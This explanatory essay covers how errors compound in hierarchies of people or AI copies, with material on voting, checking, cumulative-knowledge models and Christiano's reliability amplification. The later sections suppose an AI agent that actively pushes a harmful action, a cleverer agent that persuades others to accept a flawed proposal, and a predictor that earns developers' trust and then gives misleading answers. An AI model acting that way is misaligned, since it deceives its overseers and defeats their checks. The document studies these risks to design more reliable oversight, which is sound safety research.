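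The theorem also depends on conditions that a group of people need not meet. It assumes that every part errs independently and with the same probability, whatever it is working on, whereas people split questions because they make fewer mistakes on easy ones. It also assumes that each result goes to only one other part. If several parts can use the same result, the impossibility bound that Evans and Schulman proved earlier is weaker, starting at an error rate of 21.1% for parts with three inputs. Parts also send each other only yes or no, while a person can say how sure they are and give reasons.

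A small hierarchy can also be useful above the limit. If *ε* is 20% and each member consults three others, the theorem implies that, for any yes-or-no question that depends on at least 28 separate facts, the answer will in some cases have at least a 33% chance of being wrong. But an answer that is right two times in three may still be better than one person could manage alone.

### How far a fact can travel

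*Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) analyses a related model in which people repeat a single fact to one another. The person at the top of a tree learns the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely. They tell *b* people, who each tell *b* more, and so on, and each listener gets the message backwards with probability *ε*. Someone then guesses the original answer from what everybody on the lowest level believes. Biologists have a similar problem when they infer an ancestor's trait from its living descendants, with mutations in place of mistakes.

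The guess stays better than a coin toss, however many levels there are, if

*b*(1 − 2*ε*)² > 1

and tends to a coin toss if the left-hand side is below 1. After *d* levels, the chance that any one person has the right fact exceeds the chance that they have the wrong one by (1 − 2*ε*)^*d*. The evidence that one such belief provides is roughly the square of that difference, and there are *b*^*d* people on the lowest level. Their combined evidence is therefore roughly *b*(1 − 2*ε*)² multiplied by itself *d* times, which shrinks towards nothing if the factor is below 1. The limit on *ε* is 14.6% when each person tells two others, 21.1% when they tell three, and 34% when they tell ten.

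A consulting hierarchy has a harder task than the reader in the broadcasting model. That reader sees every belief on the lowest level and reasons about them perfectly, and mistakes happen only when people pass the fact on. In a hierarchy, information travels upwards from leaves that hold different pieces of it, and each member sees only a few short answers and may combine them badly. The broadcasting condition describes the best case for passing one fact through many unreliable people.

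Short answers account for part of the gap. With *b* = 3, one large vote among everyone on the lowest level works up to the full 21.1% error rate. If readers work upwards one level at a time, and each passes on only the majority verdict of three, the limit drops to 1/6 (about 16.7%), even if they all count perfectly. Evans and colleagues conjectured that any fixed limit on how much each reader can pass on lowers the error rate that the method can tolerate. Jain, Koehler and colleagues proved this in *Accuracy-Memory Tradeoffs and Phase Transitions in Belief Propagation* (2019). Someone who reports a two-to-one vote as a plain yes discards information that the next person could have used, so it may help to report the count as well.

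### Voting on the parts or on the whole

It can also matter which question people vote on. Suppose a drug trial is safe only if the dose is low enough and the drug does not react with the volunteers' other medicines. Both conditions are met, but each reviewer judges each condition correctly only 60% of the time, independently of the other. Only 36% of reviewers will accept both, so most will call the trial unsafe.

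If 101 reviewers vote on whether the trial is safe, they will wrongly reject it more than 99% of the time. This is Condorcet's theorem in reverse, because each reviewer is more often wrong than right about the trial as a whole. If the same people vote separately on A and on B, each majority is right 98% of the time, and both are right 96% of the time. The philosopher List discusses this kind of group contradiction in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*. With three reviewers, it happens if one accepts only A, another accepts only B, and the third accepts both. A majority then accepts each part, but only one reviewer accepts both.

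When a true conclusion has two parts, a large group voting on the whole will reject it if individual accuracy on each part is below about 71%, the square root of one half. With ten parts, the threshold is 93%. MacIver's *Boltzmann Samplers for Consistent Epistemic Actors* considers a compromise that collects votes on A, B and "A and B", then chooses the logically consistent set of answers that differs least from the votes. In the drug example, this would find the truth if reviewers were right at least 62% of the time on each part, compared with about 71% for a vote on the whole and only a little over 50% for votes on the parts.

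Voting on the whole looks better when the trial is actually unsafe, because reviewers who must be convinced of two things usually say no. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compared the two methods over a mixture of true and false conclusions. They found that voting on the parts is always better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If the reasons do not matter, voting on the whole can do better when there are few voters, they are not very accurate, and the conclusion is seldom true.

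In such cases, voting on the whole can be more accurate than voting on the parts and still be less accurate than rejecting every application. Suppose A and B are each true half the time, independently, and three reviewers are each right 60% of the time on each. By Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas, a vote on the whole is right 73% of the time and a vote on the parts 71%. A hospital that rejected every application without reading it would be right 75% of the time, because only a quarter of the trials are safe. With 101 reviewers, voting on the parts is right 98% of the time, while voting on the whole is right only about 75% of the time.

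Sometimes people judge the whole better than the parts. List gives the example of a board of experts deciding whether a space shuttle is safe to fly. If something is wrong with it, most of the experts may sense a problem without agreeing on where it is. Suppose 60% of them think the shuttle is unsafe, but a different 20% suspect each of three components. The board would ground the shuttle if it voted on the whole, but would let it fly if it voted on each component separately, because each would be judged safe by four to one. List advises finding out which questions people are more often right than wrong about, and voting on those.

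The same choice arises in a consulting hierarchy, which can repeat every sub-question or run the whole process several times and compare the final answers. In the hierarchy of 121 members where each errs 1% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, the top answer is wrong 70% of the time, so a majority of three such hierarchies would be wrong 79% of the time. For voting to help here, it has to happen lower down, where members are still usually right. If the pass-through rate is instead 0.2, the top answer is wrong only 2.3% of the time, and a majority of three hierarchies would be wrong about 0.16% of the time.

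### What repetition costs

Repeating questions at lower levels can require a very large number of people. If each member puts every sub-question to three people instead of one, and those people consult their own separate helpers in the same way, each level multiplies the number of leaves by an extra factor of 3. The table shows the effect when each member has three sub-questions, *ε* is 1%, and any wrong sub-answer that survives the vote makes the result wrong.

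| Depth | People, asking once | Overall error rate | People, asking three times | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 13 | 12.2% | 91 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 121 | 70.4% | 7,381 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 1,093 | over 99.9% | 597,871 | 1.1% |

Repetition stops errors from building up, and almost all of the remaining 1.1% comes from the person at the top. But at a depth of four, the hospital would need 7,381 people to do the work of 121. Von Neumann's construction grows in the same way, by a factor of about three for each additional step, and he called it "impractical".

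Asking several people also doesn't work for every *ε*. When *ε* is 3%, asking each question three times reduces the error rate at a depth of four from 97% to 4.7%. When *ε* is slightly above 3%, three answers per question are no longer enough, and the error rate again keeps growing as the hierarchy gets deeper.

Far fewer people are needed if they share the results of each vote. Suppose five people answer each of the 120 sub-questions, a program finds the majority answer, and everyone working on the next question up receives that same answer. The hierarchy then needs 601 people instead of 7,381, and the overall error rate is again 1.1%. A wrong majority now misleads all five people who depend on it, but with *ε* at 1%, a majority of five is wrong only about once in 100,000 questions, so the risk of a wrong majority on any of the 120 is about 0.12%. Each additional pair of voters reduces this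 risk roughly thirtyfold, so even a much larger hierarchy would need only a few more people per question.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach with AI models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. In earlier experiments, models had gone wrong after at most a few hundred moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate copy of a model, asked further copies for the same move, and passed only the winning answer to the next step. Their system made every move correctly, using relatively small models.

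The system also saved votes by not fixing their number in advance. It kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

When *p* is 90% and the required lead is two votes, the result is wrong 1.2% of the time and takes 2.4 votes on average. Always asking three people takes more votes and is wrong 2.8% of the time. Increasing the required lead by one cuts the error rate about ninefold in this example. The lead therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

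The same method could in principle make fairly careless people reliable. Kelly and colleagues found that people got 9.2% of easy one-minute questions wrong. In a hierarchy of 121 such questions, where any mistake ruins the result, asking each question once would almost always fail. If all the mistakes were random and a program counted the votes, requiring a lead of four votes on every question, including the top one, would reduce the overall error rate to 1.3% and take about 590 answers in total.

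The puzzle suited this method unusually well because Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance how to divide it into steps, and a program could check whether two proposed moves were identical. But two physicians who agree that a trial is safe will rarely write the same report, so somebody has to judge whether they gave the same answer before anyone can count their votes.

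## Checking answers before relying on them

When reports are too different to tally as votes, one person can read another's report and say whether to rely on it. Checking is often quicker than redoing the work because the checker does not have to produce an answer. A pharmacologist who needs a day to work out a safe dose may need only ten minutes to check a colleague's calculation.

### What a check is worth

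We can describe a checker by how often they pass right answers and how often they pass wrong ones. The same two rates describe a judge in a debate or a reviewer of AI-written research. Suppose an answer is 80% likely to be right, and the checker passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 such answers, the checker passes 72 of the 80 right ones and 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 92% of the answers that pass (72 of 78) are right.

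Aksu proves a general rule for this, using odds instead of percentages:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate for right answers ÷ pass rate for wrong answers)

In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1. The ratio of the pass rates is 90 ÷ 30 = 3, so the odds become 12 to 1, which is again 92%. A checker who passes right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however strict they are. The checker in the example would improve most by passing fewer wrong answers. If they passed every right answer, the ratio would rise only from 3 to 3.3. If they halved the number of wrong answers they passed, it would rise to 6, and 96% of the answers that passed would be right.

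When checkers make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply. The physician in the hospital example gives a wrong answer one time in ten, so the odds that her answer is right are 9 to 1. The hospital tolerates one wrong answer in a thousand. If her answer passes four checks, each with a ratio of 3, the odds rise to 729 to 1. Passing a fifth raises them to 2,187 to 1, which meets the hospital's standard. But if each checker rejects a tenth of right answers, the five together reject 41% of them.

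Those rejections let the hospital bring its error rate below the physician's own. Asking more colleagues could not do this, because she still gave the final answer. A checker cannot change her answer, but if it fails the check, the hospital can decline to act on it.

Checks can also stop errors from building up lower in a hierarchy. In a hierarchy of 121 members who each err 3% of the time, where any mistake ruins the result, the top answer is wrong 97% of the time. Suppose independent checkers with the same pass rates examine each member's work, and the member starts again whenever one of them rejects it. The top answer is then wrong 71% of the time with one check per answer, 13% with three and 4.5% with four. Four checks per answer take about 830 pieces of work in total, including checks and repeated attempts. Asking every question three times gave much the same error rate but needed 7,381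 people.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that starting again after a rejection does not make accepted answers more reliable if the attempts are independent and the check stays the same. In the example where each attempt has an 80% chance of being right, it has a 72% chance of being right and passing, a 6% chance of being wrong and passing, and a 22% chance of being rejected. Every new attempt has the same chances, so 6 out of 78 accepted answers are wrong whether the limit is one attempt or a hundred. Allowing more attempts only makes the hospital less likely to end up without an answer.

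This matters most for hard questions. If only 20% of attempts are right, the same check raises the odds that an answer is right from 1:4 to 3:4, so 57% of the answers that pass are wrong. A person who keeps trying until an answer passes will usually end up with a wrong one, and the checker's approval will look the same as it does on an easy question.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker is much less useful if they miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 30% of wrong answers contain a mistake that neither checker can see, and both always catch the rest. Of the original 100 answers, the first checker passes 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones. The second passes all 6 wrong ones but rejects a tenth of the right ones, leaving about 65. The share of right answers falls slightly, from 92.3% to 91.5%. If the checkers had missed mistakes independently, it would have risen to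 97.3%.

Partly shared blind spots limit what any number of checkers can achieve. If 15% of wrong answers get past everyone, the odds in this example that an accepted answer is right cannot rise above 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 to 1, even if nobody rejects a right answer. In HCH, the writer and all the checkers are copies of one person, so the share of wrong answers they all miss could be large.

Imperfect checkers can still be very useful, at least among AI models. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, repaired 67.0% of the faults in one attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one worked for 79.0% of the faults. AI checkers then chose one of the eight by rejecting weak attempts and comparing the rest in pairs, without seeing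 the hidden tests that decided whether a repair worked. Their choice was right for 76.4% of the faults, capturing 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. On two sets of mathematics problems they captured 85% and 77% of the gain, and did substantially better than a majority vote.

Checkers did much better when they had more information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the checker more information about the surrounding software while keeping the same set of repairs by another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The checker's measured advantage over guessing, when it compared a good repair with a bad one, rose from 4 to 9 percentage points, and its share of the possible gain rose from 24% to 40%. In other cases, a checker with misleading preferences made the results worse. More attempts make it more likely that a right answer is available, but they do not help anyone recognise it. No checker could have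 helped with the 21% of faults that GPT-5.4 nano did not repair in any of its eight attempts.

### How many approvals to require

If a hospital has two reviewers, it must decide what to do when they disagree. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how the arrangement of decision-makers affects an organisation's mistakes, most prominently in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). Their shorter paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), sets out the simplest case. Reviewers judge projects that are either good or bad, and tell each other only their verdicts. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability *p*, both approve it with probability *p*², and at least one does with probability *p*(2 − *p*).

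Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Requiring only one has the opposite effect. The table shows the results, and the ratio used in the odds rule, for reviewers who each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Approvals required | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, working alone | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
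| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 7.1 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 1.9 |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | 4.1 |
| Both members of either of two pairs | 87% | 17% | 5.1 |

Which rule is better depends on how many projects are good and how much harm the bad ones do. Sah and Stiglitz reduce the choice to what the organisation should do when the reviewers disagree about a project. Suppose 80% of proposed drug trials are safe. The reviewers then disagree about safe trials in about 26% of all cases and about dangerous trials in about 8%, so about three-quarters of disputed trials are safe. If a dangerous trial does no more harm than a safe one does good, the hospital should let disputed trials go ahead by requiring only one approval. If the harm is more than about three times the benefit, it should require both approvals.

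The last row of the table shows that an organisation can reduce both kinds of mistake at once by using two pairs of reviewers and approving a project if both members of either pair approve it. Requiring agreement within a pair removes most of the bad projects, and the second pair recovers many of the good ones that the first rejected. If the hospital arranges four of these groups in the same way, with each group acting as a single reviewer, the sixteen people approve 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Repeating the step with sixty-four people gives 98.7% and 0.7%. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that screening could be perfect with enough reviewers, provided each is better than chance, and that only the cost prevents this. Their argument assumes that mistakes are independent at every stage. The arrangement works here because it raises approval rates above 62% and lowers those below it, and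 each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Reviewers with different approval rates might need a different arrangement.

Reviewing projects in sequence reduces the number of reviews needed. If the hospital requires both approvals, the second reviewer needs to see only the projects the first approved, which is 70% of them when 80% are safe. If one approval is enough, the second reviewer sees only the 30% the first rejected. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) found that when every committee member reviews every project, a larger committee should require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the committee. A simple majority is best when reviewers are equally likely to make either kind of mistake and an unscreened project is worth nothing on average. The committee should require more than a majority when most projects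 are bad and reviewers approve bad ones more often than they reject good ones.

### How far back to check

Each checker so far has looked at one answer, but the mistake may have been made several steps earlier. In the drug example, someone who checks only how a colleague converted the rat dose will find nothing wrong, even if the figure from the table is false.

Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is This Correct?*, asked how far back people need to check, and how often. They were thinking of scientific literature and software libraries, where each new item builds on earlier ones and nobody plans the whole. A consulting hierarchy that stores its answers for later use would grow in a similar way. Their model, called a cumulative knowledge process, begins with one true item and adds others one at a time, in four steps:

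1. The author of a new item chooses one existing item to build on. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to one plus the number of items already built on it, so popular items attract more work.
2. With probability *ε*, the author makes a mistake. Otherwise the new reasoning is sound, but the item is still false if anything it rests on is false.
3. With a fixed probability, the author carries out a check, going back a set number of steps and examining the reasoning in each item on the way.
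4. If the author finds a mistake, or reaches an item that somebody has already marked as false, they mark everything from there up to the new item as false. Nobody builds on marked items again.

The author marks only the chain they have just followed. Other items that rest on the same mistake stay in use, much as systematic reviews often stay uncorrected after a journal retracts a trial they relied on. The mistake's effects disappear only if people eventually find all of these items too. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first studied a single mistake, with none added later, to see when this happens.

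Checks that go back only one step never get rid of a mistake once somebody has built on it without checking. The new item's own reasoning is sound, so anyone who builds on that item and checks only one step back finds nothing wrong, and the item stays in use forever.

Checks that go back two steps can expose such an item, but only when somebody builds directly on it and checks. New authors become less likely to choose it as work accumulates further along the chain, so a lot of false work may depend on it by the time one does. Marking the item breaks this work into separate pieces, and somebody must then expose each piece in the same way. Each piece leaves behind more than one new piece on average, so the mistake's effects may last forever even if authors check 99% of new items.

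Rare checks fail however far back they go. Suppose authors check a fraction *f* of new items. To see whether false work is spreading, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues count the separate pieces of undetected false work and the items at their tips, which nobody has built on yet. An unchecked item adds one to this count whenever its author builds on something other than a tip, which happens more than half the time. A check reduces the count by at most two if the author builds on a tip, and by at most one otherwise, or by less than 1.5 on average. The expected change for each new item is therefore more than

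(1 − *f*)/2 − 1.5*f* = 1/2 − 2*f*

This is positive when *f* is below a quarter. The count then tends to grow, even if every check goes back to the original mistake, because each check clears only one chain while new work branches out elsewhere.

If authors check at least six out of seven new items and go back at least five steps, the mistake's effects are certain to die out. The proof gives each undetected false item a weight that doubles with every step between it and the bottom of its piece, where a check can expose it. A check that reaches the bottom brings every remaining item in that piece at least one step closer to the bottom, which at least halves their total weight. When authors check this often and this deeply, these reductions exceed the growth in total weight on average, and the total eventually reaches zero.

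Nobody has found the exact point between a quarter and six sevenths at which errors start to die out. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also leave open whether three or four steps can be enough for items that build on a single source. Their paper itself benefited from checking, since readers found several errors in the proofs, which a revised version corrects.

The results are similar when authors keep making new mistakes. For any *ε* below 1, the effects of every mistake eventually disappear if checks are frequent and deep enough. The share of items that are false but still in use then stays below roughly *ε* times the fraction left unchecked. If 3% of new items contain a mistake and authors check 90% of new items, this limit is about 0.3%, provided 90% is often enough for the result to apply. At the same mistake rate, the effects of some mistakes can last forever if authors check fewer than about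 15% of new items.

Infrequent checks can still limit the damage if each one goes back many steps. In the model with a single original mistake, checking 10% of new items and going back at least 62 steps is not guaranteed to remove all the mistake's effects. But as the process grows, each connected piece of undetected false work shrinks towards zero as a share of the whole.

### When work builds on several sources

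Most research builds on more than one earlier result, and a member of a consulting hierarchy usually combines several sub-answers. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to cover this. If checks are frequent enough, they can eliminate a mistake's effects by going back three steps when each new item builds on two sources, or two steps when it builds on three sources. Having several sources gives a checker several routes back, so the shortest route to an error tends to be shorter than with a single source.

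These shallow checks may still take a lot of work. With three sources, checking everything within two steps can cover 3 + 9 = 12 earlier items, while following a single source for five steps covers only five. In the hospital example, the physician would have to examine the reasoning of her three colleagues and the work of all nine people they consulted, which is everyone else in the hierarchy. In a hierarchy of 121 members, people would at least share the work. If each person checked everything up to two levels below them, they would make 237 checks in total, or about two per answer. Having several sources also makes it more likely that at least one is false, which the analysis of a single original mistake does not account for.

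Brandenberger and colleagues also allowed for checkers who miss some mistakes. The chance that a checker checks an item, multiplied by the chance that they notice a mistake in it, must then be high enough. For this purpose, someone who checks every item but misses 30% of mistakes is like someone who checks 70% of items perfectly, which is below the six sevenths in the original theorem. The extended model can also tolerate a small proportion of authors who deliberately add false items and choose where to attach them.

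Errors can also survive, however much people check, if popular work attracts new work strongly enough. This can happen when the chance of choosing an item to build on grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items already built on it. In all these models, checkers never mark a true item as false. Real reviewers sometimes reject sound work, so the amount of checking that removes the most errors may not be the best amount.

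People who do research with AI have found that putting off checks causes bigger problems later. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which the AI system's failures were usually fluent and plausible. A wrong intermediate result could spread through all the later work, and any contradiction would appear far from its cause. The worst problems arose when somebody had put off a check. The mathematician contributed mainly by questioning the results, for example by asking which independently known quantity a figure had been compared with.

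### Checks that do not depend on human judgement

In some subjects, a computer program can find mistakes more reliably than a person. A proof checker takes a mathematical proof written in a formal language and checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the author writes a minus sign instead of a plus, and the next step depends on it, the program rejects that step however convincing the rest of the argument is. Aksu gives proof checkers as an example of checks with a high ratio. A check that never passes a wrong answer would have an infinite ratio, so every answer it passed would be right.

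A proof checker's advantage over a human reviewer is greatest when right answers are rare. Suppose only one in a thousand attempts to prove a hard theorem succeeds. Out of a thousand attempts, an exceptionally good reviewer who passes every right proof and only 1% of wrong ones would pass one right proof and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9% of the proofs that passed would be right. With a sound proof checker, people or AI systems can keep trying until a proof passes, and then rely on it. Later work can also build on it safely, because the program has confirmed every step back to the starting assumptions.

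This works only for questions that people can express formally. A program can confirm that 30 divided by 6 and then by 10 is 0.5, but not that the 30 is correct or that the conversion suits this drug. Even in mathematics, somebody has to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. A proof checker will also reject a correct argument that leaves out steps, so someone has to fill in details that a human reader would take for granted.

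Computer programs can also test finished work without proving it correct, as the hidden tests in SWE-bench do. But Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out that a test of the final result may not help anyone choose between partial solutions. If a hierarchy could test only its top answer, a failed test would show that something was wrong but not which member had made the mistake.

A program used as a check may itself be faulty. In the combinatorics project, a numerical error could make a search program find nothing, which looked the same as a correct report that no solution existed. It therefore helped to ask in advance what a wrong result would look like.

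## Repeated amplification: whether reliability can keep pace with capability

In iterated amplification, copies of each newly trained AI become the members of the next hierarchy, so errors that survive one round set the members' ordinary error rate in the next. Developers therefore have to keep revisiting their arrangements, whereas a hospital can leave its own alone once it has brought its error rate down.

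In October 2016 Christiano described how errors compound when amplification is repeated. Suppose an AI makes a bad decision 1% of the time, and a person combines ten of its decisions into a result that is bad if any of the ten is bad. The combination can do more than a single copy of the AI, but its result is bad about 10% of the time. If developers train a new AI to match the combination and then combine ten of the new AI's decisions, the result is bad 63% of the time. After a third round, the result is almost never good. Starting with a much more reliable AI only delays this, since an AI that makes one bad decision in a million reaches 63% after six rounds.

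Christiano called the remedy reliability amplification. It uses copies of an agent that usually works to build one that works much more reliably, without losing much ability.

### Three agents and a vote

His proposal uses three copies of the AI, which he calls agents. They discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each then approves any number of the three proposals. The group takes the action with the most approvals and settles ties at random.

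Let *ε* be the chance that an agent is bad. Christiano considered the worst case, in which a bad agent actively tries to get a harmful action chosen. If none of the three agents is bad, the group takes a good action. If two or three are bad, the scheme fails, but the chance of this is 0.03% when *ε* is 1%, the same as the chance of a wrong majority in a vote on facts.

Nearly all the risk comes from groups with exactly one bad agent, which occur about 2.9% of the time. If such a group picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, so three agents would be no more reliable than one. The scheme helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance.

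Suppose the bad agent approves only its own proposal, and the two good agents always approve their own and each other's. Each good proposal then has two approvals. If neither good agent approves the bad proposal, it has one approval and loses. If one does, all three proposals tie and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both do, it wins outright. When each good agent independently approves the bad proposal 20% of the time, the overall failure rate drops from 1% to about 0.46%. When each approves it more than about 41% of the time, picking a proposal at random would fail less often.

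Christiano hoped that repeating the process would turn even a small advantage into a large one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues have since proved a result of this kind. Suppose a judge comparing a good proposal with a bad one prefers the good one with probability 1/2 + *σ*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that most of *r* comparisons favour the bad one is at most exp(−2*rσ*²), which shrinks towards zero as *r* grows, however small *σ* is. In their software-repair tests, most of the gain came from the first comparison. One comparison per pair of attempts raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.5%, and three raised it to 76.2%.

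### Why this is harder than voting on facts

People who read the same table should report the same number, so agreement is evidence that they are right, but good plans can differ. Christiano imagined an agent that picks at random from a hundred possible answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If copies of the agent with good answers cannot recognise each other's answers as good, the bad answer looks like any other, and no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a formal version of this, in which a judge learns nothing about which option is bad from any number of proposals and so needs other information, such as a test result.

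Plans with several steps cause a further problem. Suppose three doctors each design a drug trial, and the group votes for one doctor's first step, giving a single volunteer a low dose. That step may make sense only as the start of that doctor's plan. If the others do not understand the plan, they cannot continue it or notice when the doctor goes wrong, so the group has in effect handed the whole trial to one person. Christiano concluded that the agents must develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for any two to share a plan, provided the third could settle a later dispute between them.

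The agents must also be about equally able. A much cleverer bad agent may persuade the others to accept its proposal, or steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they cannot see. If such an agent always got its way, the group would fail whenever it contained one. With *ε* at 1%, a group of three would fail 3.0% of the time, about three times as often as a single agent.

Discussion also takes up thinking time. An agent with a day to make a decision must spend part of it arguing and judging other proposals. Repeating an ordinary calculation takes more computation but doesn't make it less accurate, whereas these agents may make worse proposals because they have less time to work on them. Reliability amplification therefore takes away some of the capability the developers were trying to gain.

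### When the gains outweigh the losses

In the best case, two good agents can always agree on a good action, and the group fails only if at least two agents are bad. The table shows what happens if each round first combines ten decisions, any of which can ruin the result, and then takes a majority vote among three such results. This assumes that training copies each result perfectly.

| Rounds | Start at 1%, no vote | Start at 1%, with votes | Start at 0.1%, with votes |
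|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 63% | 13% | 0.003% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 86% | 0.00002% |

If the failure rate starts above about 0.35%, combining decisions does more damage than the vote can undo, and the damage grows with each round. If it starts below that, the AI becomes more reliable every round. Developers can then accept losing some capability in each vote, because a low enough failure rate lets them carry out several capability steps between votes.

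Christiano expected real agents to be less good at recognising each other's proposals, so that a vote would only divide the failure rate by some factor. Suppose a reliability step divides the failure rate by *R* and lowers capability by Δ, while a capability step multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and raises capability by Δ′. Alternating them makes progress if

Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*

In words, the capability gained for each factor of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost for each factor of reliability gained. The formula uses logarithms because failure rates multiply from step to step, while changes in capability add.

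In an invented example, a capability step makes failures nine times as common and adds 5 points on some scale of capability. Each reliability step makes failures a third as common, so two are needed to restore the original failure rate. If each reliability step lowers capability by 2 points, the AI finishes the cycle as reliable as before and 1 point more capable. If each lowers it by 3 points, the AI finishes 1 point less capable, and repeating the cycle lowers its capability further. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some method would restore reliability and still leave a net gain in capability, but he was far from certain.

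### What kind of failure the scheme assumes

Readers of Christiano's essay questioned whether AI systems fail in the way it describes. One pointed out that if an AI is very likely to fail on some question, combining copies of it makes failure there even more likely. Christiano replied in the comments that an agent counts as good only if it behaves well on every input, and he treated inputs where every copy fails as a separate problem.

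The reader then asked what could occasionally make an agent bad regardless of the question. If particular questions turn agents bad, the copies will tend to fail together. If the developers keep every question so small and simple that no agent ever turns bad, there are no failures to reduce. Another reader objected that combining three identical agents would not help, because the method depends on their results being independent.

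The million-step puzzle offers some evidence that AI models fail at random. Meyerson and colleagues asked the same model for the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. Sometimes a copy became confused early and argued in circles. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly one time in ten, while shorter ones were wrong about one time in a thousand. The researchers discarded overlong and badly formatted answers and asked again, which also removed some mistakes that copies had in common.

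Some shared mistakes remained. One move took 18 votes to settle because several copies mistook the disk at the bottom of a stack for the one at the top. The researchers found no obvious reason why a few moves caused so much more trouble than others. These mistakes were also failures of attention in a puzzle, so they give us little evidence about whether an AI that deliberately seeks harm would do so at random.

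### Errors that training adds

Even if the vote works, the new AI only approximates the hierarchy it learns from, so training adds errors in every round. Suppose that, in the best case above, the AI starts with a failure rate of 0.1%. If training adds 0.05 percentage points each round, the rate settles at about 0.06%. If training adds 0.1 points, the rate keeps rising until the votes can no longer contain it. The most training can add per round without this happening is about 0.09 points. A small error repeated in every round can therefore cause a scheme to fail even if it would succeed with perfect training.

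An AI can also predict each of a person's answers as well as possible and still predict poorly what many copies of that person would do together. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor showed this with an example in which a person answers 0 to one question and 1 to another. The AI has enough information to determine that the answers add up to 1, but not which answer goes with which question. If it predicts each answer separately, it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the total is wrong half the time.

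In a drug trial, for example, a person might always number the first day 0 or always number it 1. If an AI imitating them does not know which, one copy may schedule the dose for day 5 and another may schedule the blood test for day 5 but mean a different day. Testing the AI on one question at a time cannot reveal the problem, because each answer is a reasonable prediction of what the person would say.

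Taylor thought such a hierarchy could still be useful because it would resemble a team of clones with slightly different personalities, and people can usually work with colleagues who differ slightly from them. Asking several copies each question could limit the spread of individual errors. Christiano was also optimistic about this version, but not about predicting exactly what the original person's hierarchy would do. Taylor later doubted whether developers could be sure of accurate answers even to single questions. A prediction program might gain their trust by answering some questions very well and then give misleading answers to others.

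Training by reward avoids part of the problem. Suppose a person rating an AI's actions gets a random 1% of the ratings wrong. Good actions still earn much higher ratings on average, so an AI that learns to maximise its rating should still choose them. Christiano noted that this gives some protection against occasional mistakes, but incomplete protection if training does not find the best action precisely.

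### Arithmetic and puzzles

Researchers have tested parts of this process by putting AI models in the members' places. In an early experiment, EleutherAI, a research group, gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. In one test GPT-3 worked through nested brackets step by step, and in another it evaluated functions that each depended on two values of a simpler function. For the functions, GPT-3 listed the values it needed, worked them out in the same way in further queries, and combined the results in another query, much as in a consulting hierarchy.

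| Depth | Brackets, in steps | Brackets, directly | Functions, split up | Functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% right | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting the problem helped at every depth, usually by a large factor, but at depth 3 the model still got 99% of the function problems wrong. The instructions may have caused some of the errors, because one of the worked examples EleutherAI showed the model gives the value of a function as 5 and then uses 44 in the calculation.

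Arithmetic also has fixed rules for dividing a problem and combining the parts. When EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on word problems with five answer choices, the model was right 21% to 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those problems required steps such as recognizing that distance is speed multiplied by time, and the sample solutions often left such steps out.

GPT-3 is far weaker than the models that later completed the million-step puzzle. But Meyerson and colleagues told every copy which strategy to follow, so each only had to carry out a known procedure. They distinguish this kind of execution from insight, which includes working out how to approach a problem, and leave insight for future work.

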